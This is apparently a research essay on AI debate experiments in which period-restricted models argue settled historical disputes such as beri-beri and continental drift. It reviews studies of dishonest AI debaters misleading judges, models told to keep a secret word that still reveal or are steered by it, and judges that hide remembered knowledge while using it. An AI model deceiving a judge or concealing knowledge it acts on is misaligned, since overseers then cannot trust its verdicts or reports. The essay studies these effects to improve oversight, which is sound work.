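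A debater's emphasis can also reveal the outcome. Contamination was a fair objection to polywater in June 1969, but a sceptic who knew the outcome might spend all three speeches on one contaminant, human sweat. Denis Rousseau did not publish his comparison of polywater with sweat until 1971. The judge might find this suspiciously good guess persuasive because it was so specific.

Informed debaters can also answer objections that nobody has raised yet. After 1900, critics of Mendel's theory objected that traits such as height vary continuously instead of falling into distinct types. Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many factors with small effects would produce this pattern. A debater who has read Fisher can give his answer in an opening speech, and the judge of 1870 will think the theory was much better developed than it was.

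A debater's confidence is harder to control. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a lone adviser, human judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. They suggest that when GPT-4 lied badly, this was a strong clue that it was defending the wrong answer.

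A few concessions can be enough to decide a verdict. Suppose that an informed debater concedes a major point in 30% of debates when it is on the losing side and in 10% when it is on the winning side. If only Alice concedes, a judge who started at 50% should now believe that Bob is right with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 79\% .$$

The judge can reach 79% without weighing any of the evidence.

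Models also seem to argue more persuasively for what they already believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the opinions of four models on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate them. Debaters won more often when they defended their own opinion. The questions had no accepted answers, so the debaters could not have won by knowing the facts. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared many of their opinions, which would also have helped them win. When another model compared the arguments directly, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's opinion, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge that rewards these qualities might therefore favour a debater who doesn't believe its own argument.

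Telling the debaters to keep the outcome secret may not help. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were given a secret word and told to write a text without revealing it. Most wrote about things related to the word often enough to make it detectable. Claude Opus 4.6, whose word was "lighthouse", described an old man who climbed a spiral staircase and polished a great lens. Models told to actively hide the word steered away from it, which was also detectable. With the word "patience", Opus wrote about a man who threw a plate at a wall and drove off at over ninety. A debater who carefully avoids the decisive evidence could expose the outcome in the same way.

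### How far the safeguards go

The simplest safeguard is to check quotations. Khan and colleagues had a program compare every quotation with the source and mark it as verified or unverified. In a historical debate, the program could check quotations against the evidence file, so a debater could not invent a measurement or cite a later paper. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told to trust only verified ones, so deleting the unverified ones before the judge reads the speech would be safer.

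Quotation checks show that a passage is genuine, but not why the debater chose it. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which debaters could quote passages but not add arguments. Judges were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. A quotation-only rule would remove later concepts and early answers to objections from a historical debate. But in these experiments the choice of passages was enough to lead judges to the answer, so an informed debater could still reveal how the dispute ended by choosing which passages to quote.

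An experimenter could also have a filter model screen each speech for later words and facts. This would catch a mention of genes, but probably not the sceptic who keeps returning to sweat. In Li and colleagues' study, over 98% of forecasters' explanations passed an automatic check for later facts, but knowledge of the outcomes still seemed to improve the forecasts. A stricter filter might delete any argument that nobody made at the time, but it would also remove restricted debaters' original arguments, which are one of the main things a debate should produce.

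Swapping sides removes some other biases. In one debate the first model defends the true answer, and in the next the second model does. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the two models' skill, $t$ the advantage that the period's evidence gives to the true side, and $k$ the advantage that comes from knowing the outcome. The true side's total advantage is

$$t + k + (s_1 - s_2) \quad\text{before the swap, and}\quad t + k + (s_2 - s_1) \quad\text{after it.}$$

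The average is $t + k$. Averaging cancels differences in skill but not the leak, because both models have information about the outcome, and it always helps whichever one argues for the true answer.

The order of the speeches also matters. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to model judges twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time, because some judges favoured one position regardless of the arguments. The 2025 experiments on debaters' opinions found a strong bias towards the second speaker when that debater could read the first speech before replying. Having both debaters write their speeches simultaneously in each round avoids this. Michael and colleagues also withheld both speeches until both debaters had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

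None of these safeguards removes $k$. If the experiment is meant to test argument over the period's evidence, the debaters have to be restricted too.

### Debates in which the judge could not read the source

No published experiment seems to have had models debate settled historical disputes while limiting their knowledge to what was available at a given date. The closest evidence comes from debates in which the experimenter hid a text from the judge.

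Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, each with a question and two possible answers. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in speeches of up to 150 words. The debaters generated 16 versions of each speech and used the one another model rated most persuasive. The judge saw only the question, the answers and the speeches. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the judge answered correctly.

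| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Quanta Magazine's figure of 54% for model judges without a debate appears to be the consultancy score, so debate improved on a judge with no help by 28 points rather than 22. A model judge who could read the story scored about 92%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one who could read the story. People with no help scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%, so some of the questions may have contained hints to their answers.

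Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Persuasive lone advisers made judges less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for debate, but the stories contained enough to answer the questions, and a historical evidence file may not. Pointing to a decisive passage can make an argument more persuasive, but this helps the judge only if such a passage exists.

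In the earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues, the debaters were also human, and most came from a university debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.04$). On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. With GPT-4 as the debater, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, so debate offered no measurable advantage over a single adviser.

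The judges' mistakes in both experiments suggest how hindsight could distort a historical test. Khan and colleagues found that judges most often erred because the argument for the right answer was weak, usually because the debater chose poor quotations. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of judges' mistakes in debates partly to an honest debater's failure to use important evidence. An informed debater in a historical dispute knows which evidence turned out to matter, so it would omit that evidence less often. Testing with such a debater would therefore make debate look more effective than it is when nobody knows the answer.

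Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not disprove it. They also leave open whether the method would work for a scientific question with a large literature, and note that strong models may rely on knowledge that no quotation tool can check.

### Weak judges and judges with a false belief

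In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no private text. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but a lone adviser did not help them. Like Gemma, two other small open models became less accurate after reading the debates, though the drops for these two could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. They cite a similar finding from Kenton and colleagues (2024) that debate offered little benefit over answering directly when the debaters had no private information. Debate also seemed to work best when the debaters were somewhat, but not much, stronger than the judge. The findings about information are a reason to give the debaters more of the evidence file than the judge in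 a fully restricted experiment. If all three participants read the same twenty papers, the debate may add very little. The judge can see the same few extracts with and without the debate, which keeps the comparison fair.

Carro and colleagues also gave some judges false beliefs. For example, they told a model that supersonic aircraft had never existed, then had it judge a debate about American policy towards such aircraft in the 1970s. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. They instructed the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it heard strong reasons, and they acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled these conflicting demands. Restricting a judge by telling it to believe what botanists believed in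 1870 would create the same conflict, and the judge might reject Mendel only because it was playing its assigned role.

When groups of people voted and the more confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Using groups of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges did not improve accuracy significantly. Copies of one restricted model would have the same gaps and leaks, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a verdict was sound.

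### Why the COVID-19 debates did not test period ignorance

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closer to a scientific dispute. Two copies of GPT-4o debated 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and could cite reference sources. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. After a session with a single adviser, it was 60.0%, slightly lower than before the session.

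The experimenters then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. Some of the GPT-4o judges had personas that copied a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus. Judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. The experimenters also tested AI judges on claims about climate change to see whether the findings applied beyond the pandemic.

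The personas behind the 78.5% accuracy had opinions but no cutoff date, so the result is not evidence that a model can judge well while playing someone who does not know the answer. A sceptic has the same evidence as other people and interprets it differently, but a person in March 2020 did not yet have most of it. GPT-4o's reported knowledge cutoff is October 2023, so its training data covered more than three years of research on the pandemic, whatever persona it adopted. Accuracy would probably have fallen if a persona had removed that knowledge.

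In debates, the personas also didn't make GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the corresponding person's verdict 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Personas did help after sessions with a single adviser, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. The experimenters had filtered out claims whose answers depended heavily on the date. This suits a test of fact-checking, but it removes the claims on which a judge from early 2020 and a judge from 2023 would be most likely to disagree.

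A test of a judge that doesn't know later findings could instead ask whether the COVID-19 virus spreads mainly through the air, using evidence up to March 2020. The judge would need to be a model whose training ended before then, and models that old are weak.

### Fictional worlds as a control for memory

In the debates about three fictional continents, the judge could not have remembered the answers. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a continent and debated questions such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the description. It could ask another model, the oracle, a limited number of questions. The oracle had the description and answered whether the text supported a given claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

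| Questions allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

A few checks made both judges less accurate. With 20 questions the larger judge made no mistakes, but that result comes from only 39 debates, against 318 for each of the others. Some errors came from the oracle. The larger judge once asked whether a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but mentioned no dispute, and the oracle answered "no", which made an honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's whole argument. A historical judge could make the same mistake with a verified quotation from 1870.

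Such worlds can help show whether memory has reduced the debate gain on historical disputes, provided that the experimenter writes both kinds of dispute in the same style and uses the same judge and debaters. The experimenter could also write evidence that leaves the answer uncertain, and tell the debaters the outcome in only half of the debates. Comparing the two halves would measure leakage through speeches without requiring a restricted model.

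Judges may still be able to guess invented answers. The larger judge was right 98.1% of the time with no checks, but the experiment did not include judges who answered without a debate, so it is unclear how much the debates contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote both the worlds and the questions, and a model judge may find another model's idea of a plausible history easy to predict.

Familiar plots cause a similar problem. If the people of an invented island argue about whether bad air or insects spread a fever, the judge will probably think of malaria and choose insects. The experimenter can prevent this by writing two versions of the island, one where insects spread the fever and one where bad air does, and tossing a coin to choose between them. A judge who relies on the resemblance to malaria will then be right only about half the time.

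## Checking that a model reasons from the period's knowledge

After restricting a debate's participants, the experimenter has to check that the restriction worked. A model has fidelity to a cutoff date if it lacks what people learned later and has what informed people knew at the time. A model that knows nothing would meet the first requirement, so the experimenter has to test for knowledge of the period as well as for leaks.

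Beri-beri shows why both requirements matter. Underwood and colleagues mention that writers before the First World War often explained it as a fungal disease. It comes from a poor diet, and some of the evidence for this was already in print. In the 1890s Christiaan Eijkman, a Dutch physician in Java, reported that hens fed on polished rice developed a similar illness and recovered on unpolished rice. A judge with a cutoff at the end of 1910 should have information about the hens but not about vitamins, because Casimir Funk didn't coin the word "vitamine" until 1912. A judge with information about neither has no hindsight, but it would probably judge the debate worse than an ordinary doctor of 1910.

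Such a judge can learn about the hens from an evidence file. The file is less likely to include what doctors at the time took for granted, such as how far to trust an experiment on animals.

### Asking about events on both sides of the cutoff

Direct questions about later events can quickly expose a leak. Levine and colleagues revealed the early talkie model's knowledge of Roosevelt by asking it who was US president in 1936. Adding questions about earlier events tests the second requirement.

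Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT to do both. They took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, dropped those whose descriptions revealed a year, and kept the 1,744 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, could date and explain. Each period model had to identify each event and give its date, and Gemini gave the answers a strict mark and a relaxed mark. The strict mark required the right year and correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed mark required only the extra information. The table shows the percentage of events that four period models recalled. TimeCapsuleLLM is a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Unlike the other three, it was not trained to follow instructions and can only continue a text.

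| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best record in the table on later events, recalling nothing about any of the 1,350 tested. It is also the least useful model in the table, because it failed the strict test on all 394 earlier events. Checking only for leaks would make it look like the best choice for a historical debate.

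A low leak score can therefore reflect poor recall. TypewriterLM recalled something about only 20.3% of earlier events, most of which its training text probably mentioned. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its 0.6% score on later events suggests that its training text covered about $0.6/20.3 \approx 3\%$ of those later events. The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. The true shares may be higher, because models recall events less well from a few stray documents than from hundreds of ordinary ones.

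HISTORY-EVENT is also limited by its choice of events, which favours those well known today because Gemini had to know each one. Luo and colleagues add that the test would not detect later social values. A leak can also depend on how a question is worded. For example, the second version of TypewriterLM did not exactly repeat the first version's answer about the Civil Rights Act.

Kocur asked the largest Polish period model when the Berlin Wall fell. It answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and took the union to be a dynastic one. These mistakes are better evidence that the model lacks later knowledge than a refusal would be, because a model can refuse even when it could answer correctly.

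Questions from old reference books and textbooks test the second requirement more thoroughly than questions about famous events do. *Chronologic*, by Underwood and colleagues, includes 94 questions on facts and definitions, 78 on inference from given information, and 62 that test whether a model declines to answer when the answer requires later knowledge. On free-form answers to the knowledge questions, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Gemini knows far more of what people knew a century ago, although it fails the first requirement completely.

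talkie may know more than it can put into an answer. When Underwood and colleagues instead measured which of several answers a model found most probable, the version without post-training chose correctly on 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34.1% for its modern twin. After post-training, talkie's score fell to 25.1%. An experimenter who tests only the conversational version might blame the training text for knowledge that post-training had made harder to reach.

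For a debate on beri-beri, someone could write a similar examination from the medical literature published before 1911, with questions on Eijkman's hens, the rival theories, and what doctors of the time considered a sound trial. No one seems to have published a study that tested a judge on the literature of a dispute before it heard the debate.

### Surprise, year by year

A model may fail to recall an event and still find a description of it familiar. Levine and colleagues therefore measure how surprising a text is to a model, which is perplexity on a different scale. For a text of $n$ tokens that takes up $b$ bytes of storage, the surprise in bits per byte is

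$$S = \frac{n}{b}\log_2(\text{perplexity}).$$

An English letter usually takes one byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison of models that split text differently.

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's average surprisal for each decade on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Surprisal is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. The average rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. On HISTORY-EVENT, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's surprisal averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. Surprisal for Llama 3.1 8B, a present-day model, stayed roughly flat across decades.

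A small leak would barely change these curves, just as it would barely change perplexity averaged over news headlines. The curves also don't separate unfamiliar events from unfamiliar language. A description of a 1960s spaceflight contains words that would raise a 1930 model's surprise whether or not its training text mentioned the flight. Surprise also began to rise shortly before the period models' cutoffs, so the bend in the curve does not mark an exact date.

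An experimenter with access to a model's probabilities could apply the measure to a single dispute by comparing two sentences in the language of 1910, one saying that beri-beri comes from a germ and the other that it comes from a lack of something in the food. If a model with a 1910 cutoff assigns the second a much higher probability, the experimenter should check its training text for medical books published after 1910. This is also a proposal, and the result would need careful interpretation because some doctors already held the second view in 1910.

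### Later words and modern prose

Kocur measured surprise for individual words by writing a period-style sentence for each of 14 words from after 1918 and 14 period words. His largest model's surprise was 3.95 bits per byte on the later words and 0.89 on the period ones. For Bielik, a present-day Polish model, the figures were 1.26 and 1.39. Kocur had used the later words to filter the training text, so he repeated the test with 14 other later words, including "radar" and "penicillin", and his model's surprise was 4.00.

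The test can miss later ideas expressed in old words. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A list of later medical terms would likewise miss a claim that a disease comes from something lacking in the diet.

Checking a model's own writing for later words is an even weaker test. Kocur's largest model used none of the listed words in 64 passages. But Bielik, a modern Polish model, also used none in 64 when he told it that it was continuing a Polish newspaper from 1905. Genuine text from the corpus contained one listed word in a sample of the same size, so finding one in a model's writing would prove little.

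A passage can be recognisably modern even if it contains no modern words. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 medical textbook, which calls the heart's stroke the "real cause" of the flow of blood, with a present-day model's phrase, "primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the combination is rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes, which the textbook's phrase does not. Because people easily overlook such differences, they trained a model to estimate when a passage was written. Its typical error was about 17 years on genuine texts from 1831 to 1930.

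By this measure, the conversational version of talkie sounded 12.6 years too modern on average, about three times GPT-6 Astra's error. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a century of text does not teach a model to tell its decades apart. A style test would therefore rank a model that knows how every famous dispute ended above one trained only on old text. The test can help find debaters whose language would reveal that they are not from the period, but it is weak evidence of whether a judge has hindsight.

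### Blind comparison by historians

Experts can notice anachronisms that no word list contains, but they find the task hard. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether answers written by models were plausible for a writer in 1914. After practising together, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time. Since they called most answers plausible, they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

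$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It came to 0.554, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The experts often had to look up the facts of 1914, and they struggled with matters of attitude, such as how ethnocentric a writer of the time would have been.

This first test also included no genuine passages, so it did not measure how often the experts would have rejected real prose from 1914. Readers find it easier to pick the genuine passage out of four, as other experts did in the second test. In *Chronologic*, however, two readers who ranked the same pair of answers agreed only two-thirds of the time, though the sample deliberately included many difficult pairs.

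Historians could compare a debate judge's written reasons with reviews of the same dispute from the period, without knowing which were which. They might notice that the judge dwells on a point that nobody at the time thought important. No published study seems to have done this with a judge's verdicts. The comparison would miss hindsight that led the judge to an argument common in the period, and it would wrongly penalize a judge for finding a good new argument in the old evidence.

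### A change in accuracy at the cutoff

If a model lacks later knowledge, its accuracy should fall for events after the cutoff date. Experimenters have used such drops to estimate when the training data of current models ends. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on news questions dropped abruptly for events after December 2024.

Such a fall, like the surprise curves, would not reveal a few late documents about one dispute. The lack of a fall is also hard to interpret, because a model that recalls little from before or after the cutoff will hardly show one. This happened with GPT-5.4 on scientific advances, and it would happen with a period model that had poor recall. The method also needs many equally difficult questions for each year, and no field has enough scientific disputes to supply them.

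### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that an experimenter asks a model $n$ independent questions about later events and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

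A model that gives 300 clean answers, with no sign of later knowledge, could still leak such knowledge in as many as 1% of its answers. Kocur's 64 clean passages are consistent with a leak rate of up to almost 5%. talkie passed the strict test on all 1,025 later events, which puts the upper bound on its leak rate at about 0.3%, but it still contains some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

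The formula assumes that every leak shows when somebody asks about it. If a question brings out leaked knowledge only with probability $d$, each question reveals a leak with probability $pd$, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

A model's recall rate for earlier events gives a rough value for $d$. TypewriterLM's rate on the relaxed test is about 0.2, so 300 clean answers would still be consistent with a leak rate of 5%. For TimeCapsuleLLM on the strict test, $d$ is close to zero, so a clean result is almost no evidence against leakage.

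The questions also have to be independent. If 20 of them are about the same war, a model could answer them all from one leaked history book, so they count for much less than 20 separate tests.

A greater limitation is that the bound applies only to the kind of event the experimenter asked about. Three hundred questions about wars, elections and treaties may show that few general histories from after the cutoff got into the training text, but they would not detect medical textbooks from after the cutoff, which rarely mention such events. The experimenter needs to know whether the model has learned how the dispute under debate ended, not the average leak rate for world history.

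An experimenter needs to ask several questions about a dispute to check whether the model has learned its outcome. If it has, and each question has probability $d$ of revealing this, the chance that $k$ independent questions all miss it is $(1-d)^k$. With $d = 0.2$, it takes 14 questions to reduce this chance below 5%. The questions are never fully independent, so 14 is a minimum. For beri-beri, the experimenter could ask what a vitamine is, what Funk proposed in 1912, or what two Dutch chemists in Java crystallised from rice bran in 1926. To estimate $d$, the experimenter could ask similar questions about medical disputes that had ended by the cutoff, whose outcomes the model should have learned. No published study seems to have tested a single dispute this way.

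### Knowledge that a model hides and still uses

All of these calculations depend on the model's answers reflecting what it knows. When Asai and colleagues had Llama 3.3 deny that wars and battles had ever happened, they used only events it could date correctly when it was given no cutoff. An examiner who saw only the denials would think the model knew almost no history after the cutoff.

A model can also follow an instruction to withhold information and still be influenced by that information, as with the forecasts whose explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff. The secret-word experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?* offer a way to measure this influence. A second model read two stories and guessed which one the writer had produced while holding a given secret. Without any influence, the guesser would be right half the time. It did worse than chance with most writers told to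 avoid the secret, which is also evidence of influence.

In a set of disputes evenly split between vindicated and refuted claims, a judge that is right only 20% of the time before hearing any evidence is as suspicious as one that is right 80% of the time. The low-scoring judge may have recalled the outcomes and given the opposite answers because it was playing someone from the past.

An experimenter who tries out a check on a small model may also wrongly conclude that a larger judge is free of hidden influence. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not leak their secret words, but in two families of models, the guesser was right 83% to 84% of the time for models with 12 billion parameters or more.

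### The judge's verdict before any argument

An experimenter can ask the judge for a verdict before it has read any documents or speeches. Debate researchers already record such verdicts to calculate the debate gain, and the same verdicts can be used to test for leakage. If the judge gets 85% of an evenly split set of disputes right at this point, it has some source of information other than the debate.

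A judge's correct answer may come from memory, from wording that reveals the answer, or from good reasoning based on background knowledge that people had at the time. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a way to separate memory from reasoning. A present-day model rated 2,795 claims from a fact-checking dataset as true or false without searching for evidence, then rated them again after software had removed the names. For claims that the press had reported widely in 2020, the model went from full confidence in them to rejecting them.

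Removing names also removes information, so even a model with no memory of the outcomes might do worse. To check this, the experimenters repeated the test with GPT-2 XL, whose training text ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Its measure did not fall, while the present-day model's fell by 0.291, and the paper attributes most of that fall to memory. The control is less convincing than it looks because GPT-2 XL is a weak model, and a model that cannot assess a claim with the names included would not do much worse without them.

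The experimenter could compare a model's answers to a question about "beri-beri" and to one about a nervous disease common among people who live on rice. A present-day model would recognise the disease from either version, so removing names works better for obscure disputes than for famous ones.

The experimenter can then ask the judge directly how the dispute ended. This should happen in a separate conversation after all the verdicts are in, because the question reveals that there was an outcome. It is worth asking both with and without the judge's usual instructions, because a judge that names the outcome only without them still has the knowledge, and the instructions are hiding it. A judge that names the outcome in either case has failed the first requirement, but one that doesn't may know it but fail to recall it. No published debate experiment seems to have tested a judge's ignorance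 of a historical outcome this way.

### Evidence files with the decisive findings reversed

The most direct way to test whether a judge uses the evidence is to change it. In the beri-beri file, the experimenter would swap "polished" and "unpolished" wherever a document reports what happened to the hens, so that they fall ill on unpolished rice. A judge that reasons from the file should then become less confident that something in the outer layer of the rice prevents the disease, while one that relies on memory will stay as confident as before.

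No published experiment seems to have given a debate judge a reversed file on a historical dispute, but researchers have tried similar tests elsewhere. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 model judges a question, an official answer and a candidate's answer, and asked them to mark the candidate against the official answer. It then replaced the official answer with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible one. Half of the candidates' answers matched the official answer, so a judge that marked every candidate wrong would score 50%. The table shows the judges' accuracy on school science questions.

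| Judge | True official answer | Random false answer | Plausible false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Most of the judges often rejected candidate answers that matched the false official answer, even though they only had to compare the two. When the false answer matched a judge's own mistaken belief, the judge's accuracy barely changed. So the judges could follow the instruction, but often failed when it conflicted with what they remembered. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem, and larger models were not consistently better.

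Lee and colleagues found the largest drops on the science questions, one of the four sets they used. They suggest that models hold scientific facts especially firmly because these are precise and do not change. The outcomes of famous scientific disputes are facts of the same kind.

GPT-5 did much better, but its score is only limited evidence that it would judge a historical debate well. Its instructions specified which answer to treat as correct, whereas a debate judge has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The judge's memory can affect that decision even if the judge follows its instructions.

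*Profit Mirage* (2025) altered the inputs to systems that use language models to trade shares. One of them, FinMem, kept 82% of its predictions, and its confidence hardly changed. The paper interprets this as reliance on memorised patterns. A system might also keep its prediction because it cannot interpret the new information, or because the change was too small to matter. The experimenter should therefore also give the judge a reversed file about an invented disease. If the judge changes its verdict to follow the evidence in that file but not in the reversed file on beri-beri, it is probably relying on memory for beri-beri.

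A careless reversal would make the file contradict itself. If the hens fall ill on unpolished rice in Eijkman's paper but on polished rice in a later survey, the judge may reasonably distrust both. The experimenter has to change the finding in every document that mentions it and also reverse any independent evidence, such as reports on prison diets. *LastingBench* (2025) automates part of this with a program that finds the passage an answer depends on and a model that writes several versions contradicting what it learned in training. The program keeps the version that most reduces the perplexity of the original question, which suggests that the new passage still fits the question. This works for one passage, but a person would still need to check that a file of fifty papers is consistent.

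Comparing the two files also gives a rough measure of how much memory affects the judge. Let $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the judge's probability $p$, which is zero at 50%. Suppose that the evidence contributes $e$ with the original file and $-e$ with the reversed one, and that whatever the judge brings with it contributes $m$ both times. Then

$$\ell_{\text{original}} = m + e, \qquad \ell_{\text{reversed}} = m - e, \qquad m = \frac{\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{reversed}}}{2}.$$

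The table lists invented verdicts on the theory that later won. The last column converts $m$ back into the probability the judge would give without any evidence.

| Judge | Original file | Reversed file | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the evidence | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Uses only its memory | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Uses both | 90% | 40% | 71% |
| Cannot follow the evidence | 50% | 50% | 50% |
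| Recognises the altered file and plays along | 97% | 20% | 74% |

The judge in the last row would pass a simpler test that checked only whether the verdict changed, because it answers from memory when the file agrees with history and follows the file when it detects a contradiction. The calculation still reveals its reliance on memory, because its verdict on the original file is more confident than the evidence justifies.

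The value of $m$ reflects prior opinion as well as memory. A doctor in 1910 might have favoured a germ before reading any of the evidence, because germs had recently explained many other diseases. For a judge with only that background, $m$ would be negative, so a clearly positive value would suggest that the judge remembers the outcome. The experimenter can estimate the value due to prior opinion alone by giving the same files to a model that never saw the outcome, if one exists that can follow them. The calculation also assumes that the reversed evidence is as strong as the original. A third file, with the decisive findings deleted, would test this, since the judge's verdict on it should be close to the one in the last column.

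## One dispute under all four methods: continental drift at the end of 1930

Nobody seems to have staged a debate about continental drift between models limited to what geologists knew in 1930. This section describes how an experimenter could set one up, and all the verdicts in it are invented. The cutoff date is December 31, 1930, which is also the cutoff for the training text of the period model talkie.

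Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. Most American geologists rejected the idea, and general acceptance came only in the 1960s. In April 1969, Turcotte and Oxburgh wrote in *Continental drift* that most earth scientists accepted it as a geological fact. The answer key is therefore reliable, and the cutoff falls more than thirty years before the dispute ended.

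### The question in the terms of 1930

The debate question has to specify two continents and a distance, because some of Wegener's opponents agreed that continents move. The American palaeontologist Charles Schuchert, one of his fiercest critics, accepted that continents seemed to have moved horizontally by some unknown amount. Wegener placed the submerged edges of South America and Africa against each other, while the South African geologist Alexander du Toit left a gap of 400 to 800 kilometres. A question that covers both versions is whether the two continents lay less than 800 kilometres apart in the Carboniferous period, when much of the world's coal formed. Alice argues that they did and have since separated, and Bob argues that they have always been about as far apart as they are now.

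Bob should be free to choose his own explanation for the similarities between the continents. Schuchert thought a wide land bridge had once joined them and later sunk. Another American, Edward Berry, believed in neither land bridges nor drift.

The debaters may use "displacement hypothesis" and "continental drift", since both terms were in print by 1928, but not "plate tectonics" or "sea-floor spreading". The experimenter would include this dispute in a larger set and pair it with a refuted claim from the same field and decade. One candidate is the idea that the earth was expanding as heat built up inside it, but the experimenter would first have to check that this idea had comparable support.

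### The case for movement

Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011) reprints long extracts from both sides. Krill calls it a revisionist history and openly favours Wegener's side, so it is a better guide to which documents exist than to how convincing they were.

In the fourth edition of his book (1929), Wegener claimed that drift solved three problems. Related land animals and plants had lived on both sides of an ocean, but the land bridges supposed to have carried them could not easily have sunk. Ice sheets had covered parts of Africa and South America that are now warm. Mountain ranges seemed to need more sideways pressure to form than a shrinking earth could supply. Wegener compared matching the rocks on two coasts to fitting together a torn newspaper and then checking whether the lines of print ran across the tear.

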